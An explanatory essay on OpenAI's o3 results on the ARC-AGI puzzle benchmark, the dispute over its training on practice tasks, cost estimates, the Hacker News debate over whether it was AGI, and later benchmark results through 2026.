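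In spring 2025 Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reported that the 87.5% score was no longer on the leaderboard, which now had a note saying it showed only systems costing less than $10,000. The new price doesn't explain the removal, because even at the earlier price of $60 per million tokens, the semi-private run alone had cost 34 times the limit.

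### The dispute over "tuned"

ARC Prize labelled the model "o3 (tuned)" on its chart. It explained in a note that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 easy practice tasks, and had shared no further details. ARC Prize added that it had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much the training contributed to the score.

Many readers took "tuned" to mean that OpenAI had built a special version of o3 for the test. An OpenAI employee denied this and said the company had used the same general model for all its o3 evaluations. According to the employee, the ARC tasks were "a tiny fraction" of the training data, and the final model had received no additional training specific to the puzzles. Altman had said something similar on the livestream, but part of his remark is inaudible and listeners disagreed about what he had ruled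 out. Chollet said the practice tasks had adapted the model to ARC-AGI, as they were meant to. He saw no sign that OpenAI had generated artificial puzzles to raise the score.

These accounts are compatible. A few hundred tasks can be a tiny share of the training data and still teach a model the format and the kinds of rule to expect, particularly if the model attempts each task many times during reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not disclose whether it used the tasks this way.

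The employee's account may also explain why there was no version of o3 untrained on the puzzles to test. If OpenAI had added the puzzles in a separate last step, it could have given ARC Prize the model as it was before that step. With the puzzles mixed into general training, a clean comparison would have required training the model again without them.

The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated* argues that OpenAI defeated the puzzles' purpose by letting o3 practice, because they are meant to show whether a system can learn from scratch. "Cheated" is too strong, because the rules allowed practice and o3 was scored on different tasks. The leading contest entries had also trained on the same practice puzzles, and often on many altered copies of them. But it is fair to criticize the comparison with GPT-4o and o1-preview, which ARC Prize had tested as general models with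 a basic prompt. Those models may have had some preparation too, since many language models train on text from GitHub, the code-sharing site where the public puzzles and their solutions are stored.

### Chollet's theory of how o3 worked

Chollet had long argued that larger language models would not solve ARC-AGI, so he needed to explain why o3 had. He thinks of a language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human writing. A prompt retrieves the program that fits it best, and the model runs that program on the input. He called this "memorize, fetch, apply". A model that works this way can become highly skilled at familiar tasks, but it fails when no stored program fits.

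According to Chollet, a system needs two things to handle a new task: a stock of reusable pieces and a way to recombine them into a program for that task. For example, a puzzle might require mirroring a shape and then recolouring whichever half is larger. An older model might have a program for each operation but be unable to combine them in the right order if it had not done so before. Chollet held that the o-series models could do this, with the chain of thought serving as the new program, written in English instead of code.

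Chollet acknowledged that he could only speculate about how o3 found the right chain of thought. He suggested that it searched through many possible chains while answering, perhaps much as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero searches through moves. AlphaZero uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, exploring continuations from a position and spending more effort on promising branches. Chollet presumed that a separate evaluator model judged which lines of reasoning o3 should pursue. He thought this search explained why one puzzle could use tens of millions of tokens.

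He also saw two weaknesses in such a system compared with the program search he had proposed as a route to AGI. First, its plans are written in English, so another model has to evaluate them and may do so badly on unfamiliar problems, whereas a computer can run a program and check its output against a puzzle's examples. Second, he believed that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled, so it could not teach itself as AlphaZero had.

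Lambert thought that inferring a tree search was an understandable mistake. Dividing the early cost estimate by o1's price gives roughly 80 million tokens per puzzle, far too many for a single chain of thought, so some elaborate search seemed necessary. But the tokens were spread over 1,024 samples. The published counts work out at about 55,700 tokens per sample, below the 100,000 that Willison gives as the full o1's output limit, so an ordinary chain of thought could account for each sample. The average in the 6-sample run was almost identical, as one would expect if OpenAI had repeated the same process more often.

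OpenAI employees also described o3 as just a model trained with reinforcement learning. A looser version of Chollet's idea could still be true, since a model can do a kind of search within a single chain of thought by trying an approach, rejecting it and trying another, without a separate evaluator or a tree. DeepSeek-R1 soon showed that training with rewards that a program can check could produce this behaviour, which also weakened Chollet's claim about expert-written chains. However, R1 is only evidence of what is possible, and OpenAI may have built o3 differently.

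Chollet concluded from the results that "architecture is everything" and that nobody could have achieved them by putting more computation into GPT-4. His claim about GPT-4 was well supported, since earlier models had gained little from growing larger, but the evidence for a new architecture was much weaker. Lambert's simpler explanation was that OpenAI had scaled up o1's method, perhaps on a larger base model.

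### The o3 that people could use

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, but it was a different model from o3-preview, the one ARC Prize had tested. OpenAI confirmed this to ARC Prize, and *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) lists the differences. The released model could take images as input and had less test-time compute than o3-preview, and OpenAI had adapted it for chat and other products. OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI-1, although ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure likely because the public tasks are online.

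On the semi-private set, the released o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium it returned answers for only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. At high it answered only 37 tasks and got 82% of them right. ARC Prize kept that result off the leaderboard because the tasks whose answers came back first tended to be easier.

The 53% was well below o3-preview's 75.7% with six samples, but well above the 32% Knoop listed for o1 at its high setting. OpenAI's progress on these puzzles therefore did not depend entirely on deliberate practice with them. The gap of about 23 points between the 53% and o3-preview's score may come from the 300 practice tasks, the extra samples, or the change of model, and ARC Prize's tests cannot separate these causes.

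## The Hacker News argument over o3 and AGI

Hacker News users discussed o3 mainly under ARC Prize's page, while OpenAI's material got few points. Most readers therefore learned about o3 from Chollet's essay, which Willison called the most insightful coverage of the model he had seen. Several commenters pasted its passage on AGI into the thread. OpenAI also announced strong programming and mathematics results that day, and a few commenters found those much more impressive, but commenters kept returning to the puzzles.

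### Chollet's verdict

Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough because it could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He did not think it was AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. ARC Prize was preparing ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format. Based on early tests, Chollet thought o3 might score under 30% on it even with high compute, while a smart person with no training would score over 95%. He held that AGI would arrive only when nobody could invent tasks that were easy for people but hard for AI.

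One commenter liked this criterion because no single benchmark could settle the matter. Another objected that a failure to find such tasks might only show the limits of the people looking for them. Others preferred tests based on work. One would believe in AGI when a model could start with nothing on the internet and earn money. Another wanted to treat a model as an apprentice and teach it a whole job that nobody had trained it to do. This test combines OpenAI's interest in useful work with Chollet's interest in learning.

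### Were the puzzles a toy problem?

One commenter compared o3's result to computers' victory at chess. The commenter argued that chess programs had been of little use because chess was too far from anything practical, and that the same might prove true of Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles. Someone replied that nobody had seriously expected chess programs to matter outside chess, whereas Chollet had designed his puzzles to test general thinking. The reply's claim about chess is doubtful, since a commenter elsewhere in the thread quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who listed chess among the things early AI researchers took as signs of intelligence.

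An impressive result on one task can be a poor guide to performance on another that looks easier. A commenter who used to work with amputees described artificial hands that could play Mozart at five times normal speed but could not pick up a coin or zip up a jacket. The patients found them about as useful as a metal hook. A programmer can fix the movements for a piano piece in advance, but zipping up a jacket requires constant adjustment as the fabric moves.

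Some commenters thought the puzzles were unfair to language models, which receive each grid as rows of numbers instead of a picture. A person would struggle with the numbers too. Another commenter disagreed, pointing to the puzzle about blue squares that o3 had failed. Its pattern is easy to find in the numbers because two of the squares share a horizontal coordinate and two share a vertical one. The commenter later added that o3 had apparently found the pattern but gone wrong on a case that the examples left ambiguous.

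One commenter got closer to the real disagreement by proposing to redraw the puzzles with hexagons. The commenter predicted that people would barely notice the change but that o3, having trained on squares, would fail badly. Someone replied that a little training on hexagons would fix this without new technology. Both could be right. The extra training wouldn't matter to a customer who wants hexagon puzzles solved, but under Chollet's definition, a system that its developers must retrain for a small change is not very intelligent.

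Later evidence supports the critics in one respect, since a model with great practical ability can still score poorly on puzzles. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a later set of small puzzle games. The same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

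### Was it brute force?

Another commenter was not impressed that more compute had produced a higher score. They compared it to using a huge systematic search to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, which is known as the travelling salesman problem. Such a method can look good on small problems but be hopeless on larger ones. A computer can check all 181,440 possible round trips through 10 cities almost instantly, but for 20 cities there are about 60 quadrillion.

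The comparison doesn't fit o3 well. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to fill a ten-by-ten grid with ten colours, and o3 made at most 1,024 attempts at a puzzle, so it must have ruled out nearly all the wrong answers when choosing what to try. One commenter pointed out that o3 also couldn't keep submitting answers until one was correct, because the rules allowed only a couple of guesses.

The complaint about diminishing returns was stronger, because about 170 times as many tokens had added only 12 points. One commenter feared that the compute needed might grow exponentially with problem difficulty, in which case cheaper chips would never offset the increase.

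### The forecast of 20 to 25 years

A comment near the top of the thread estimated how long o3 would take to become as cheap as a person. It put the cost of the 1,024-sample run at about $3,400 a puzzle. A person paid $20 an hour would cost between 3 cents and $1.67 for five seconds to five minutes of work, and the comment gave $2 as the pay for an online worker. That made o3 roughly 1,000 times as expensive. Closing that gap requires about ten halvings of the cost (2¹⁰ = 1,024), which would take 20 to 25 years if the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2 to 2.5 years.

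This estimate covered only improvements in hardware. The commenter thought there was a good chance that better algorithms would close the gap sooner. Another user tried to work out how much sooner, allowing a factor of two each for Google's more efficient chips, a better search method and better use of many machines at once. That would bring the cost down to $425 after four to six months of work, and better hardware would close the remaining gap in 10 to 14 years. On the first commenter's assumptions, that last step would take 14 to 17 years, because cutting the cost by a further factor of 125 takes about seven halvings.

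Someone else guessed three years. Chollet gave no date but told readers to plan for these abilities to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline".

Even three years was too cautious an estimate. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 a puzzle. A similar score had cost roughly $4,500 a puzzle a year earlier, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* later reported that a model dated 31 July 2026 scored 89.0% at 2 cents a puzzle, about 1/250 of the $5 that ARC Prize had paid people.

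The cost fell by a factor of 171,000 in 19 months, from $3,420 for o3-preview at o1's price to 2 cents for DeepSeek's model. Hardware improving at the commenter's rate would have taken 35 to 43 years to cut the cost that much. In 19 months it would have cut the cost by only about 40%, so almost all of the fall came from something other than better chips. If DeepSeek's model made only the two attempts that the rules allow, instead of 1,024, that accounts for a factor of 512, and each attempt also became about 330 times cheaper.

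Some of this progress may be specific to the puzzles, because developers had years to train on the public ones. o3-preview's cost is also an estimate, but even if the true figure was a hundred times lower, the cost still fell by a factor of 1,700. The first commenter was right to expect more from algorithms than from hardware, and the person who estimated the software savings put them far too low.

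### Memory and reliability

Other commenters doubted that any language model could be AGI while it retained nothing between conversations. A model's weights don't change as people use it, and one commenter dismissed databases and web searches as inflexible workarounds for this. Someone replied that ChatGPT already stored memories about its users, and that it made more sense to judge the model together with the software around it. Another user said that programmers face the same problem, because coding software fits as much of a project's code as possible into the prompt and then starts again from zero on the next request.

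ARC-AGI-3 has since been a good test of this argument. Its games come without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal, and remember them over many turns. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by keeping the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and condensing long conversations. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

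In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a similar difference. At its maximum reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With OpenAI's own memory features it scored 98.6% and cost a third less. The sceptics were right that forgetting held models back, and surrounding software could do a lot about it, as the person who replied to them had said. But this kind of memory covers a single game, so the results don't show that a model can get steadily better at a job over several months, as an apprentice would.

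Reliability was a separate worry. One commenter asked why o3 could solve only about 70% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from software projects, when people had estimated that about 90% of the fixes would take less than an hour. A user who had tested o1-preview on it at length replied that some of the tasks were unfair. In one, the bug report mentions a single type of error, but the hidden tests also check for a second type because the original programmer had fixed both. A model that fixes only the reported error will fail. Unfair tasks were a good explanation for part of the shortfall. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions.

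### Which humans?

Commenters also disagreed about whether o3 had reached human level. One quoted scores Chollet had posted on X: 70–80% for an average person off the street, above 95% for a graduate in science or engineering, and 99–100% for a panel of ten random people. By those figures, o3's 87.5% was above the average person's score but below a graduate's.

Some readers couldn't see how ten random people would beat a graduate, and one imagined them working as a committee. Another commenter gave the likelier explanation, that only one of the ten has to solve the puzzle. If each person independently has a 64% chance of solving it, the chance that all ten fail is 0.36¹⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. A panel can therefore score nearly 100% even when its members score much lower individually.

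One commenter mistook the prize threshold of 85% for the human score and suggested that o3's lead of 2.5 points might reflect human reasoning that people can't put into text. Another user corrected the mistake and gave 64.2% as the average for online workers on the public evaluation tasks, against 82.8% for o3 with six samples. That comparison is also flawed, because workers paid by the task have a reason to rush. A fair summary is that o3 beat the average online worker and trailed careful, well-educated people.

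ARC-AGI-2 has the same ambiguity. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and that ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. Collectively, people therefore solved 100% of the set, but the average test-taker scored 60%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

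### The case for taking o3 more seriously

One commenter argued that o3 provided an algorithm for human-level performance on the ARC-AGI puzzles, so anyone who thought the puzzles measured general reasoning should accept that "we have an algorithm" for that too. They added that a lot of work remained to extend it to other fields. This argument was awkward for people who had cited low ARC-AGI scores as proof that language models could not reason. They had to either credit o3 with reasoning or conclude that the test had never measured it. Chollet avoided this dilemma because he had treated the test only as a way to detect progress.

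Another user thought o3 was "pretty much AGI". The puzzles require combining several kinds of basic knowledge, such as symmetry and counting, and finding the right level of abstraction. o3 had done this and also scored very well in science, mathematics and programming. When others brought up the easy puzzles it had failed, the user looked at them and decided that they depended on connection and movement, which are hard to learn from text and still images. The user expected training in simulated worlds to solve this. This was a significant concession, since people solve these puzzles without special training.

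Several commenters thought Hacker News readers were underrating the trend. One remembered earlier threads in which people had treated the puzzles as proof that AI models were not intelligent, and had tried to talk the commenter out of predicting that models would soon solve them. A sceptic compared the excitement to the 1990s, when a new game engine came out every six months and people called each one photorealistic, then forgot it within a year. The sceptic acknowledged, though, that the best engines kept improving.

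One of the best forecasts came from a commenter who called ARC-AGI "a silly benchmark". They saw o3 as a larger o1 and argued that OpenAI now had a proven way to train models to superhuman performance wherever attempts were easy to make and answers easy to check, as in programming. Their argument explains the next two years better than the debate over whether o3 was AGI. Models made enormous progress in programming and mathematics, but GPT-5.6 Sol could still get stuck in a simple game despite being able to solve a famous conjecture.

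### ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's First Exam

Later results supported Chollet's prediction that o3 would score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even at high compute. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2025, it estimated that o3 would score 4% at low compute, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. In May, *ARC-AGI-2*, a paper by Chollet and colleagues, reported a score of 3% for o3. Neither figure is from a 1,024-sample run, so they don't directly test his prediction for high compute.

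AI systems learned to solve nearly all of the new puzzles in less than two years. The company Poetiq reached 75% by adding its own prompts and code to GPT-5.2. The Decoder described this as the first score above the human average. One observer objected, much as commenters had in 2024, that the method was specific to ARC-AGI and might not transfer to real problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which was about the score Chollet had expected from a smart person.

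Small teams also caught up. The best contest score on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% with open-source programs that can run offline. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize (EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026).

Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3. After the set launched in March 2026, the top score in an early ranking cited by R&D World was 0.50%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% using its memory features. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than models, but at its maximum setting Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is the median among players who finished a level, and excluding those who failed probably makes it harder to beat.

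The argument over cost resumed with the new games. A commenter in a 2026 Hacker News thread put the model's cost at $360 a game. ARC Prize had paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the model cost roughly 28 times as much. In 2024, the estimated gap had been 1,000 times, on much simpler puzzles.

ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world. Chollet had said before ARC-AGI-2 existed that passing his tests would not be enough, and that harder ones would follow. Some readers will still see ARC Prize's decision as moving the goalposts. In the 2024 thread, a commenter had already quoted the old joke that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet".

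His criterion also covers tests that other people devise. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, collects 544 questions that are easy for people, based on questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

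A small error rate can produce a drop like that. If a model has a 97% chance of answering a question correctly each time, and its errors are independent, it will answer correctly five times in a row only 86% of the time. People make occasional slips too, so a fair comparison would hold them to the same standard.

Taken literally, Chollet's criterion had not been met in November 2026, because researchers could write questions that were easy for people but that the best models sometimes got wrong. But few of those questions were hard for the best models on a single attempt. Whether such questions count against AGI depends on how reliably a model must succeed before a task stops being "hard for AI", which Chollet did not specify in 2024.
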